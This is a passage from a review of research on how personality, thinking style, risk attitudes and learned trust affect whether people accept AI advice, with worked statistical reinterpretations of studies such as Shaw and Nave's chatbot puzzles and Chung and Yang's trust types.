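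The measure of following is a bigger problem. Because the arrow was random, someone who ignored it would still match it about five times in ten. Participants who believed it came from an AI matched it 5.02 times on average, and their scores varied less (a standard deviation of 1.36) than chance alone would produce (1.58). There is little sign that participants were following the AI, so the game was a poor test of why some people might follow it more than others. It also could not separate good use of advice from bad, since the arrows were no better than guesses.

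In a later study, *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, people with an internal locus of control were instead more accepting of AI. The two results can both be true, because a person who feels in control may welcome AI as a tool but still want to be able to overrule it. But neither result is good evidence that locus of control changes how people treat a recommendation.

### Three aspects of thinking style

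Need for cognition is a person's tendency to seek and enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers measure this motivation by asking people whether they like hard problems. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, which researchers measure using questions with right and wrong answers. Cognitive reflection is the habit of stopping to question the first answer that comes to mind.

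The usual measure of cognitive reflection is a set of short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but people have to notice that their first answer needs checking.

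A wrong AI recommendation arrives quickly, often sounds confident, and gives people who want to finish no reason to keep thinking. People who enjoy thinking may be more likely to check it, and those who reason well may be more likely to find the mistake if they check.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In their first experiment, 359 people typed their answers in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to work alone and gave the other 238 a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same screen. These participants could consult the chatbot as much or as little as they liked and could ignore its responses.

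Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, selected at random for each puzzle, along with a short explanation. It was wrong about half the time, and participants had no warning. After the puzzles, they rated their confidence and filled in questionnaires on trust in AI, need for cognition and need for closure (a wish for definite answers). They then had two minutes for a 13-question test of fluid intelligence. Participants with a greater need for closure tended to adopt more of the chatbot's answers.

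People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give false advice. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), even though half of the available advice was false.

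The figure of 80% overstates how often the chatbot led people astray. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the very mistake that people tend to make unaided, so some of those who followed it would have given it anyway. A better estimate comes from comparing the groups. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, the changes in correct answers per 100 consultations were:

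$$\text{wrong advice: } \frac{31.5 - 45.8}{0.528} \approx -27 \qquad \text{right advice: } \frac{71.0 - 45.8}{0.544} \approx +46$$

People lost about 27 correct solutions for every 100 consultations in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer, which is a serious loss but much less than 80. They gained about 46 per 100 when it gave a right answer. Because the gains outweighed the losses, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did better on average than people without one (about 51% correct against 46%).

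### Who followed the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave related three of the measures to what people did with the chatbot. The table gives odds ratios per standard deviation.

| | Consulting the chatbot | Following it when it was wrong | Solving the puzzle when it was set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

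Two of these effects are very large by the standards of research on individual differences. If a person follows wrong answers 80% of the time, someone one standard deviation higher in trust would follow them about 93% of the time, and someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence about 48%. The estimates are imprecise. For fluid intelligence, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.12 to 0.44, which corresponds to following wrong answers between 32% and 64% of the time.

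The effect of trust is harder to interpret because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. A participant who spotted that the chatbot was wrong would reject its answer and then give it a low rating, so the odds ratio of 3.47 could partly reflect how catching a mistake lowers trust. Participants also took the fluid intelligence test at the end, but their scores are much less likely to depend on what the chatbot had told them.

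People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. Once they had consulted it, however, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Much of their advantage may come from consulting it less often, so that they see fewer wrong answers. They may also turn to the chatbot only when they are stuck, and are then poorly placed to judge its answer. That would hide a real difference in how carefully they check.

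The first experiment is also too small to rule out such a difference, because the confidence interval for need for cognition (0.36 to 1.51) includes a strong protective effect. Shaw and Nave later pooled their three experiments, which included 1,372 people. When people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, they followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still made a mistake 7% of the time. Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition multiplied the odds of following the wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by 0.46. The corresponding odds ratios were 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust in AI.

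By the estimates above, consulting the chatbot is worthwhile on average as long as it is right more than about 37% of the time. A person who enjoys thinking and therefore seldom consults it would do worse as a result if the system were usually right, as most systems in practical use are.

People who prefer to solve puzzles themselves can still like AI. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* reports that people with a higher need for cognition were more accepting of AI, although those in Shaw and Nave's experiment used it less. A general survey measures attitudes toward the technology, and someone who enjoys thinking may find it interesting without wanting it to take over the part of a task they enjoy.

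Cognitive reflection remains untested as a predictor of who accepts AI advice. Shaw and Nave used the puzzles that normally measure it as the task in their experiments, so they had no separate score to predict behaviour. People who are good at these puzzles would presumably resist the chatbot's wrong answers to them, but that is close to true by definition. A proper test would measure cognitive reflection beforehand and then give people advice on a different task.

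### Catching mistakes without accepting less advice

A person who checks recommendations well need not accept many fewer of them. If most of the advice is right, checking mostly confirms it.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and people follow right and wrong answers at the rates in the first experiment. They would accept about 91 recommendations, of which 8 would be wrong. Someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, who follows 48% of wrong answers but still follows 93% of right ones, would accept 88, of which about 5 would be wrong. Over-reliance would fall by two fifths, but the total would fall by only three recommendations. If this person also recognised right answers slightly more often and accepted 96% of them, the total would still be about 91.

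Something like this may have happened in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, in which 485 people solved the same kind of puzzles, about half of them under a time limit. Among people who consulted the chatbot, fluid intelligence did not significantly predict whether they followed it (odds ratio about 1.09). That analysis appears to have combined right and wrong answers, whereas the effect in the first experiment concerned only wrong answers. If more intelligent participants accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two effects would cancel out. Alternatively, the first experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The pooled result for wrong answers supports the first explanation, but it includes the first experiment's data, so it is not an independent check.

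Trust in AI, by contrast, raised the odds of following the chatbot overall in the second experiment, by a factor of about 2.5 per standard deviation. Similarly, the dermatologists who were more inclined to trust took more of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

### Broad personality and measures closer to the task

In Yu's meta-analysis, trust in AI had an average correlation of 0.10 with agreeableness, 0.25 with propensity to trust and 0.70 with how able people judged the AI to be. These correspond to about 1%, 6% and 49% of the variation in trust. People's opinion of the system's ability therefore predicts their trust far better than their personality does.

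The strongest of these correlations, between judging a system competent and trusting it, is not very informative. The two judgments are nearly the same, and a person who has just used the system bases both on that experience. A broad personality trait such as agreeableness exists long before the experiment and is unlikely to change because a chatbot gave a bad answer, but it is so remotely related to the decision that it has almost no influence on it.

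Both problems affect fluid intelligence less. It is directly relevant to whether a person can find the mistake, and a few minutes of using the AI should hardly change it. It is therefore the best-supported predictor of catching wrong advice among the traits covered here, but so far only for puzzles that anyone can solve with a little arithmetic. Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than intelligence when judging a photograph of a skin lesion, because someone who has never learned what a melanoma looks like could not find the error through general reasoning.

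## Attitudes to risk and uncertainty

People who can't tell whether an AI recommendation is right must still decide whether to accept it. Some people take risks readily, some want any answer as long as it is definite, and some avoid options whose odds they can't estimate. These differences could plausibly affect who accepts AI advice, but in theory only under certain conditions, and the experimental evidence for such an effect is weak.

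### Four attitudes and how researchers measure them

| Attitude | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude | How a person weighs a spread of outcomes whose probabilities are known | Choices between lotteries, or a rating of one's willingness to take risks |
| Ambiguity aversion | Dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown | Choices between lotteries with stated and unstated odds |
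| Intolerance of uncertainty | Finding it distressing not to know what will happen | Questionnaire |
| Need for closure | Wanting a definite answer soon, and disliking open questions | Questionnaire |

A risk-averse person prefers £50 for certain to a coin toss for £100 or nothing, although both are worth £50 on average. The classic test of ambiguity aversion, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two colours. When drawing a red ball wins a prize, many people prefer the first urn. They still prefer it when black wins instead, although the second urn can't be worse for both colours.

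The two questionnaire traits come from psychology. Rautu (2018), in *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits*, traces intolerance of uncertainty to research on why people worry, and need for closure to research on how people form and hold beliefs. A patient who can't sleep before a test result shows intolerance of uncertainty, while a committee member who wants to vote now, whatever the outcome, shows need for closure.

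Questionnaires hardly separate need for closure from intolerance of uncertainty. Rautu compared scales for these two traits and for the related trait of intolerance of ambiguity. For each scale, Rautu estimated a general factor, meaning what the answers to all its questions have in common. These factors were identical or nearly so in two American samples, but not in an Italian one. An American study that reports an effect of need for closure may therefore have found an effect of disliking uncertainty in general.

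People's answers to the questionnaires also seem to have little connection with how they choose. *How people say they feel about uncertainty*, from the Computational Social Science group, summarises an experiment in which Kamil Fuławka, Yannik Paul and Anya Pedersen asked 100 people to choose between hypothetical painkillers with different chances of success and possible side effects. In one condition participants read the probabilities, and in the other they learned them by sampling outcomes. Participants gave side effects more weight than benefits and misjudged small probabilities, but neither tendency correlated with how much they said they disliked uncertainty. With 100 people, a correlation below about 0.20 would not have reached statistical significance, so a weak relation remains possible. Because the choices were hypothetical, they also may not have caused the distress described in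 the questionnaires.

### When risk attitude can change a decision

Suppose an answer is simply right or wrong, and the stakes are the same whichever answer a person gives. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, and let $u(R)$ and $u(W)$ be the values the person places on being right and being wrong. The expected value of giving the answer is:

$$p\,u(R) + (1-p)\,u(W) = u(W) + p\,[u(R)-u(W)]$$

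The term in square brackets is positive for anyone who would rather be right than wrong, so the expected value rises with $p$. Cautious and bold people may value the outcomes differently, but both do best by choosing the answer more likely to be right. If they think the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right and their own has a 40% chance, both should switch to the AI's. Risk attitude should therefore make no difference in the many advice experiments that pay a fixed sum for each correct answer.

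Risk attitude can matter when one option has a wider spread of outcomes than the other. Suppose a bank customer can keep €100 or lend it, with a 90% chance of getting back €120 and a 10% chance of getting back nothing. Lending is worth €108 on average, so a customer who cares only about the average will lend. Economists often represent risk aversion by a curve that flattens as the sum grows, such as the square root. On that curve, keeping the money is worth $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and lending it is worth $0.9 \times \sqrt{120} \approx 9.9$, so a customer with this curve keeps the money.

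Risk aversion favours the safer option, whether or not the AI recommends it. A cautious customer will reject an AI's advice to take a loan even while fully believing its estimate of the odds, but will readily accept advice against a loan. A study that pools advice to take a risk with advice to avoid one could therefore find no relation between risk attitude and acceptance, even though risk attitude had affected many of the decisions.

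The same holds for a doctor who must decide whether to remove a suspicious mole. Let $B$ be the cost of removing a harmless mole and $M$ the cost of leaving a melanoma. Removal is the better choice when:

$$p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of melanoma. A doctor who considers missing a melanoma 19 times as bad as an unnecessary removal should operate when $p$ exceeds 5%. A more cautious doctor, who considers it 49 times as bad, should operate when $p$ exceeds 2%. If an AI put $p$ at 3%, only the more cautious doctor would operate, even if both trusted the AI equally.

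### When the AI's accuracy is unknown

Ambiguity aversion can matter even when all errors are equally costly. Suppose a person knows that they answer 70% of questions correctly, and knows only that the AI's accuracy lies somewhere between 60% and 90%. They must decide, before seeing any answers, whether to leave a set of questions to the AI. A common model of ambiguity aversion assumes that people put a weight $a$ on the worst case and the remaining weight on the best case. This person will choose the AI if:

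$$0.60a + 0.90(1-a) > 0.70 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Someone who gives the best and worst cases equal weight treats the AI as if it were 75% accurate and uses it, while someone who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case treats it as if it were 67.5% accurate and does not. Publishing the AI's accuracy would remove this disagreement. If it were 75%, for example, both would use the AI.

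The calculation changes once the person and the AI have given different answers to a yes-or-no question. The person's own answer is then no longer 70% likely to be right, because disagreement with an adviser is evidence against it, and how strong that evidence is depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chances are:

| | AI's answer is right | Person's answer is right |
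|---|---|---|
| If the AI's accuracy is 60% | 39% | 61% |
| If the AI's accuracy is 90% | 79% | 21% |

The AI's answer is now more likely to be right than the person's own in both the worst case (39% against 21%) and the best case (79% against 61%). Under the same model, everyone should switch to it, however averse they are to ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion should therefore have more effect on whether people hand a task over to an AI than on whether they yield in a single disagreement. People who fail to lower their confidence in their own answer from 70% would still behave as in the first calculation.

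### Two opposed predictions

Need for closure and intolerance of uncertainty work differently, because they concern how it feels not to know. Consider someone deciding whether to check a recommendation before accepting it. Checking is worthwhile if:

$$\Delta p \times V > c + k$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance of a right answer from checking, $V$ is the value of being right, $c$ is the effort, and $k$ is the discomfort of leaving the question open for longer. If checking adds five percentage points and a right answer is worth £2, the benefit is 10p. A person who puts the effort at 6p will check. If they put the discomfort at another 5p, the total is 11p and they will accept the recommendation without checking.

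On this reasoning, people who dislike uncertainty should accept more AI advice because it settles the question. But checking may relieve a person who fears a bad outcome, which would make $k$ negative. For that person, the AI may be another source of uncertainty, since they can't see how it reached its answer or tell when it will fail. This leads to the opposite prediction, that people who dislike uncertainty should reject AI advice and rely on their own judgement or a human expert.

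In *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion?*, Schecter, Bogert and Lauharatanahirun (2023) reported three experiments with 451 participants that measured both tolerance for uncertainty and sensitivity to its source. Someone sensitive to the source might prefer a 70% chance that their own answer is right to a 70% chance that an algorithm's is. Both measures were related to how readily participants accepted algorithmic advice. Either prediction implies such a relation, so finding one doesn't favour one prediction over the other. Participants as a whole leaned towards the algorithm's advice, though in some circumstances they leaned away from it. The overall preference is hard to reconcile with a widespread fear of AI as an unknown source.

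### Risk attitude and accepted advice

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) tested risk attitude in a task with fixed stakes, where the derivation above predicts no effect. The study asked 216 people in Britain to judge whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won at home, and paid them £0.20 for each correct answer. Participants saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer. They switched to its answer in 45% of these 2,669 cases, although the AI was right in 62%.

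Neither willingness to take risks nor loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) predicted switching. The researchers measured loss aversion with a lottery task and found an odds ratio of 1.00 per point (95% confidence interval about 0.87 to 1.15). The estimate for risk-taking, 1.23 (about 0.71 to 2.12), is much less precise, so the result is consistent with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

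Participants' confidence in their first answer was a much better predictor of switching than their general attitude to risk. Someone who was 20 points less confident on a 100-point scale was about 10 percentage points more likely to switch.

Risk attitude was, however, related to stated preferences. About half the participants could choose whether an algorithm, human experts or both together selected the information that the AI used. Those more willing to take risks were more likely to prefer the algorithm, or the combination, to experts alone. But participants followed the advice equally often whichever method had selected the information, so a survey of preferences alone would have given a misleading picture of how they used advice.

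Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied decisions in which the options did differ in the spread of their possible outcomes. They gave customers of a large German savings bank €100 for each of ten real personal loans and asked them to lend the money or keep it. The customers decided once alone and once after advice, and the researchers paid out one decision for some of them, drawn by lot. The advice came from an AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from the same banker and AI presented as a banker alone. The final analysis included 130 customers.

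Customers rated their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the 87 who received advice from the AI or from the banker with the AI, each extra point on the scale was associated with a drop of 1.1 percentage points in the share of final decisions that matched the advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the study does not establish an effect in either direction.

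The analysis could miss an effect of risk attitude for two reasons. It combines advice to lend with advice not to lend, and caution should make customers less likely to follow the first and more likely to follow the second. It also controls for each customer's first decision, when cautious customers may already have turned down the risky loans. The result therefore suggests that risk attitude has little effect on how much customers defer to advice in general, but it cannot show whether cautious customers resist advice to take a risk.

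The source of the advice had a clearer effect. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. Following the advice more often also gave them higher payoffs, because it was right on seven of the ten loans. The increase in matching was 21.3 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier and 9.4 points for the rest. Yang and colleagues conclude that a human adviser is most reassuring when people feel uncertain. This evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the 11.9-point gap between the two increases has a margin of error of about 17 points if the two estimates are independent. However, a later online experiment found a similar pattern.

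Uncertainty about accuracy is a poor explanation for customers' rejection of the AI, because those who received advice from the AI alone were told how accurate it was. Those who thought the advice came from a banker alone received no such figure, yet they followed it about as often as those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI. In the online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that emotional trust in the adviser explained the difference better than beliefs about accuracy did.

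### Conflicting advice about a share

In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) showed 804 people a website with two opposite recommendations for the same share. Half of the participants saw a recommendation to buy from the algorithm and one to sell from human analysts, and the other half saw the reverse. Participants rated their intention to follow each recommendation on a seven-point scale.

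People more willing to take risks reported stronger intentions to follow both the algorithm (4.39 against 3.57 for the more cautious half) and the analysts (4.17 against 3.28). Across all participants, the two intentions were positively correlated (0.37), even though one recommendation was to buy and the other to sell. The ratings seem to reflect a general openness to investment tips more than a choice between two sources.

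Most of the relation between risk-taking and following the algorithm also disappears when one takes account of people's attitude to algorithms. Risk-taking correlated with the intention to follow the algorithm at 0.23, but risk-takers also thought better of using algorithms for investment, and that opinion correlated with the intention at 0.69. From the three published correlations, one can work out the relation among people with the same opinion of algorithms:

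$$\frac{0.23 - 0.69 \times 0.31}{\sqrt{(1-0.69^2)(1-0.31^2)}} \approx 0.02$$

In their main analysis, Pal and colleagues still attribute about 1% of the variation to risk-taking. However, they split participants into two groups on each scale, so opinions still differed widely within each group, and those differences may account for the 1%.

Pal and colleagues also found that the effect of risk-taking depended on whether participants liked algorithms. Risk-takers were more inclined than cautious people to follow the algorithm if they liked algorithms (4.98 against 4.24), but less inclined if they disliked them (2.74 against 3.09). They suggest that cautious people who dislike algorithms may still treat the recommendation as a safety net. A simpler reading is that risk-takers acted more boldly on whatever opinion they already held. Either way, a willingness to take risks does not by itself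 make a person receptive to AI. These results concern stated intentions in an imagined situation, and the researchers did not analyse advice to buy and advice to sell separately, which would have tested risk attitude better.

### Need for closure and the wish for an answer

The best behavioural evidence that people accept AI advice in order to end uncertainty comes from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which participants solved puzzles and could consult an unreliable chatbot. When participants consulted it, the odds that they adopted its answer were 2.11 times as high for each additional standard deviation of need for closure. Participants adopted about 86% of the answers they received on average, so someone whose need for closure was one standard deviation above average would have adopted about 93%.

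The estimate is fragile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 4.25, which includes both a trivial effect and a very large one, and its p-value was 0.036. Shaw and Nave tested need for closure against three outcomes. Even if it affected none of them, at least one of three independent tests would give a p-value this low about 10% of the time. Shaw and Nave did not measure the trait in their two later experiments, so they could not check whether the result replicated.

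Need for closure did not predict how often people consulted the chatbot (odds ratio 0.96). This counts against the idea that people use AI to escape open questions, since those with a high need for closure would then be expected to consult it more. The pattern suggests instead that they were less willing than others to reopen a question once they had an answer, which fits the model above, in which discomfort discourages checking.

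Need for closure also had no detectable effect on accuracy (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.56 to 1.24). The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who tended to adopt whatever it offered would get both extra correct answers and extra mistakes.

Other research suggests that advice need not sound certain for people to accept it. Across the 11 studies in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people predicted sports results, other people's preferences or deaths from COVID-19, and could choose an adviser's forecast over their own. In all but one study, participants were at least as likely to choose the forecast with a confidence interval as without one, and this did not depend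 on the advice being good.

These studies examine average reactions to advice in general, so people with a strong need for closure may still react badly to an estimate given as a range. But the studies weaken the case for hiding an AI's uncertainty to make its advice acceptable. They also suggest that people dislike getting no usable estimate from an adviser, which is closer to ambiguity than to risk.

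### Preferring a less accurate forecaster

People sometimes reject an algorithm because it is too consistent. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

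Suppose an algorithm's forecast is always off by 5, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 6. If dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, however, the comparison reverses:

$$\text{algorithm: } \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24 \qquad \text{human: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{12} \approx 1.73$$

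The human forecaster is now more attractive, because only the human has a chance of being exactly right. Somebody with these preferences is risk-seeking about errors and accepts a larger average error for a better chance of a perfect forecast.

The preference matters more as events become harder to predict. In experiments described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own forecasts more often as unpredictability rose, although greater unpredictability lowers any forecaster's chance of a perfect answer. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they were more likely to be exactly right. In fields such as investment and medicine, where uncertainty is unavoidable, people may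 therefore reject even the best possible algorithm.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 further studies that point to the same preference. A random number generator might produce whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common and an average of 3.2. A statistical model that minimises squared error will predict 3.2, which can never occur. A person who wants to be exactly right will say 5. If that person keeps their answer after seeing the model's, an experimenter who measures the weight of advice will record a rejection, even though the person may fully accept the odds behind the model's prediction and only want the answer most likely to be exactly right.

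This preference cannot affect choices when answers are simply right or wrong, because there are no near misses. It may be reasonable where only the best forecast earns a reward. Dietvorst suggests that people could have learned it from winner-takes-all contests, among other possible causes. The experiments show that the tendency is common, but people who gamble with money are not necessarily the ones who reject algorithms in this way.

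### Doctors and other professionals

There is little evidence on how clinicians' tolerance of uncertainty affects their use of AI advice. The experiments on risk attitude involved bank customers, prospective investors and online volunteers, and the puzzles that Shaw and Nave used posed no danger. Results from such groups may not apply to doctors, who face uncertainty every day and are trained to handle it.

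Research on higher stakes does not fill the gap. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, few of which measured behaviour. In one that did, a high-risk scenario lowered people's trust in AI relative to their trust in a human adviser, but it affected their reported trust more than their reliance. In several of the six, the risk was hypothetical and participants could not come to harm.

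A useful study of clinicians would need to measure how they respond to an AI's warnings separately from how they respond to its reassurance. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer should be quick to accept a warning and slow to accept reassurance. If the study combined the two kinds of advice, that doctor could have the same switch rate as a colleague who is indifferent to risk, even if the two doctors sent quite different patients for surgery.

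## How people differ in revising trust after correct and incorrect advice

Most of the traits covered so far describe how a person approaches an AI before knowing much about it. People also differ in what they learn from its record. After the same ten recommendations, eight right and two wrong, one person may trust the system more than at the start, while another may have stopped relying on it.

### A model of learned trust

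Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this learning with four numbers for each person. Two of them, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, stand for the person's favourable and unfavourable expectations at the start. The other two are weights: $w_s$ is how much a success counts for that person, and $w_f$ is how much a failure counts. Each success adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $w_f$ to $\beta$. Trust is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1. After $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, it is:

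$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{\alpha_0 + n_s w_s}{\alpha_0 + n_s w_s + \beta_0 + n_f w_f}$$

Suppose two people start with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, so their trust is 3/5, or 0.60. A success has a weight of 1 for both, so when the system gets a case right, their trust rises to 4/6, or 0.67. The system then makes a mistake. For the first person, a failure has a weight of 2, and trust falls to 4/8, or 0.50. For the second, it has a weight of 6, and trust falls to 4/12, or 0.33.

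The starting values matter less as experience accumulates. If the system is right a share $r$ of the time, trust eventually settles at:

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With a system that is right 80% of the time, the first person's trust settles at 0.67 and the second's at 0.40. Trust settles at 0.80 for someone who gives successes and failures equal weight. In this model, if a general readiness to trust affects only the starting values, its effect fades with use, but the effect of a difference in the weights is permanent.

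The influence of initial trust fades more slowly when $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are larger. A person who starts at 3 and 2 and a person who starts at 300 and 200 both have an initial trust of 0.60, but a first failure of weight 2 lowers trust to 0.43 in the first person and only to 0.598 in the second. Researchers could not distinguish these two people with a questionnaire given before the first trial.

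Many studies find that a failure changes trust more than a success does. Some of this difference would appear even if people weighed successes and failures equally, because a success raises trust in proportion to $1-\text{trust}$, while a failure lowers it in proportion to trust. At a trust of 0.80, a failure would then lower trust four times as much as a success would raise it.

If both weights are 1, the model is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to the system's success rate. A person who gives failures more weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, because trust is more than an estimate of accuracy. Someone may know that a system is right 80% of the time and still trust it less because its errors have serious consequences.

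People seem to update their estimates of an AI's accuracy more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI in the right direction but only about half as much as the rule prescribes, with an average rise of about five points where it should have been ten.

The relative weight people give to an AI's successes and failures also depends on the system. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated separate learning rates after right and wrong answers. When the AI was overconfident, participants' baseline trust changed more after an error (a rate of 0.46) than after a correct answer (0.29), but with some other patterns of AI confidence the two rates were closer. Although these estimates are for whole groups, they are a reason to doubt that a person's weights, measured with one system, would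 be the same with another.

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who searched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. When the model was given a person's rating every tenth trial, its predictions had a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. But some people's ratings fluctuated in ways the model could not track, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang therefore proposed three types of people, which they called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

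### Three types of trust

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for the same types in a larger experiment with 130 people, most of them in their early twenties. In each of 100 ten-second trials, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle near the centre of the screen while checking whether any of four drone photographs showed a person. They could see only one display at a time, so they lost points on the circle task when they looked at the photographs. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial, and was right in 62% to 70% of trials, depending on the group. After every trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right, then rated their trust in it.

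Chung and Yang sorted people by two measures, their average trust and how far their ratings departed from the Beta model's predictions.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Trust over the session | Fairly high, changes gradually | Low throughout | Swings widely |
| Typical error of the model | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
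| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Score for the circle (of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Score for detection (of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |

The types differed in behaviour as well as in ratings. Disbelievers checked far more often and lost points on the circle. They did not do reliably better at detection, where slow answers also lost points. Their total was about 120 points below that of the Bayesian decision makers. This gap resulted from the scoring, which gave the circle twice as many points as the photographs, and a task with a larger penalty for missed threats could have favoured the disbelievers. Chung and Yang did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong alerts, so it is unclear from their results which type relied on the detector more appropriately.

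The model predicted disbelievers' ratings almost as well as those of Bayesian decision makers, so the names of the types are a little misleading. The two types differed in their initial trust and in how they weighted successes and failures. Disbelievers' average fitted values imply an initial trust of about 0.18, against 0.64 for Bayesian decision makers. For disbelievers, a failure had about 15 times the weight of a success (6.48 against 0.43), whereas for Bayesian decision makers, a success had slightly more weight than a failure (2.21 against 1.88).

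The oscillators' fitted weights were close to zero (0.04 and 0.07) because their ratings scattered widely. In the fitted model, the same parameters determine how slowly trust moves and how widely a person's ratings scatter, and only small values allow a wide scatter. The small weights therefore don't show that oscillators ignored what the detector did. "Oscillator" is a label for someone the model doesn't describe, who might react strongly to the last trial or two or might just move the slider carelessly.

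People may well differ by degree rather than fall into three distinct types, with no natural boundary between a disbeliever and a sceptical Bayesian decision maker. The sorting method, k-means clustering, divides people into as many groups as the researcher requests. Chung and Yang chose three using a common rule of thumb, which is to stop adding groups when another one no longer improves the fit much. They sorted people separately at each of the five levels of reliability and found all three types every time, but there were only 14 oscillators in total, fewer than three per level on average. Each participant attended only one session, so we don't know whether people stay the same type from one day to the next.

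### Predicting a person's type from a questionnaire

Before the experiment, participants answered questions on 28 characteristics. Seven of these differed significantly between the types.

Disbelievers expected less of automated systems before using this one. They scored lower on performance expectancy, the belief that such systems would improve their work (5.24 out of 7, against 5.73 for Bayesian decision makers), and on the "high expectations" part of the perfect automation schema. They also scored higher on neuroticism. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, intellect (having wide interests and a lively imagination), positive affect (feeling cheerful and energetic) and "masculinity", which in this questionnaire means support for traditional gender roles. The positive affect scores may reflect only participants' mood that day.

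The types did not differ significantly in propensity to trust, risk-taking, or scores on reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. With only 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

If none of the characteristics mattered, about one or two of the 28 tests would be significant by chance. Seven were, so some of the differences are probably real. It is hard to say which, because the smallest p-value was 0.008, and a strict correction for 28 tests would require one below 0.0018.

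Chung and Yang then built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the seven scores that ends in a predicted type. They report an accuracy of 70.0%, but 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type every time would be just as accurate.

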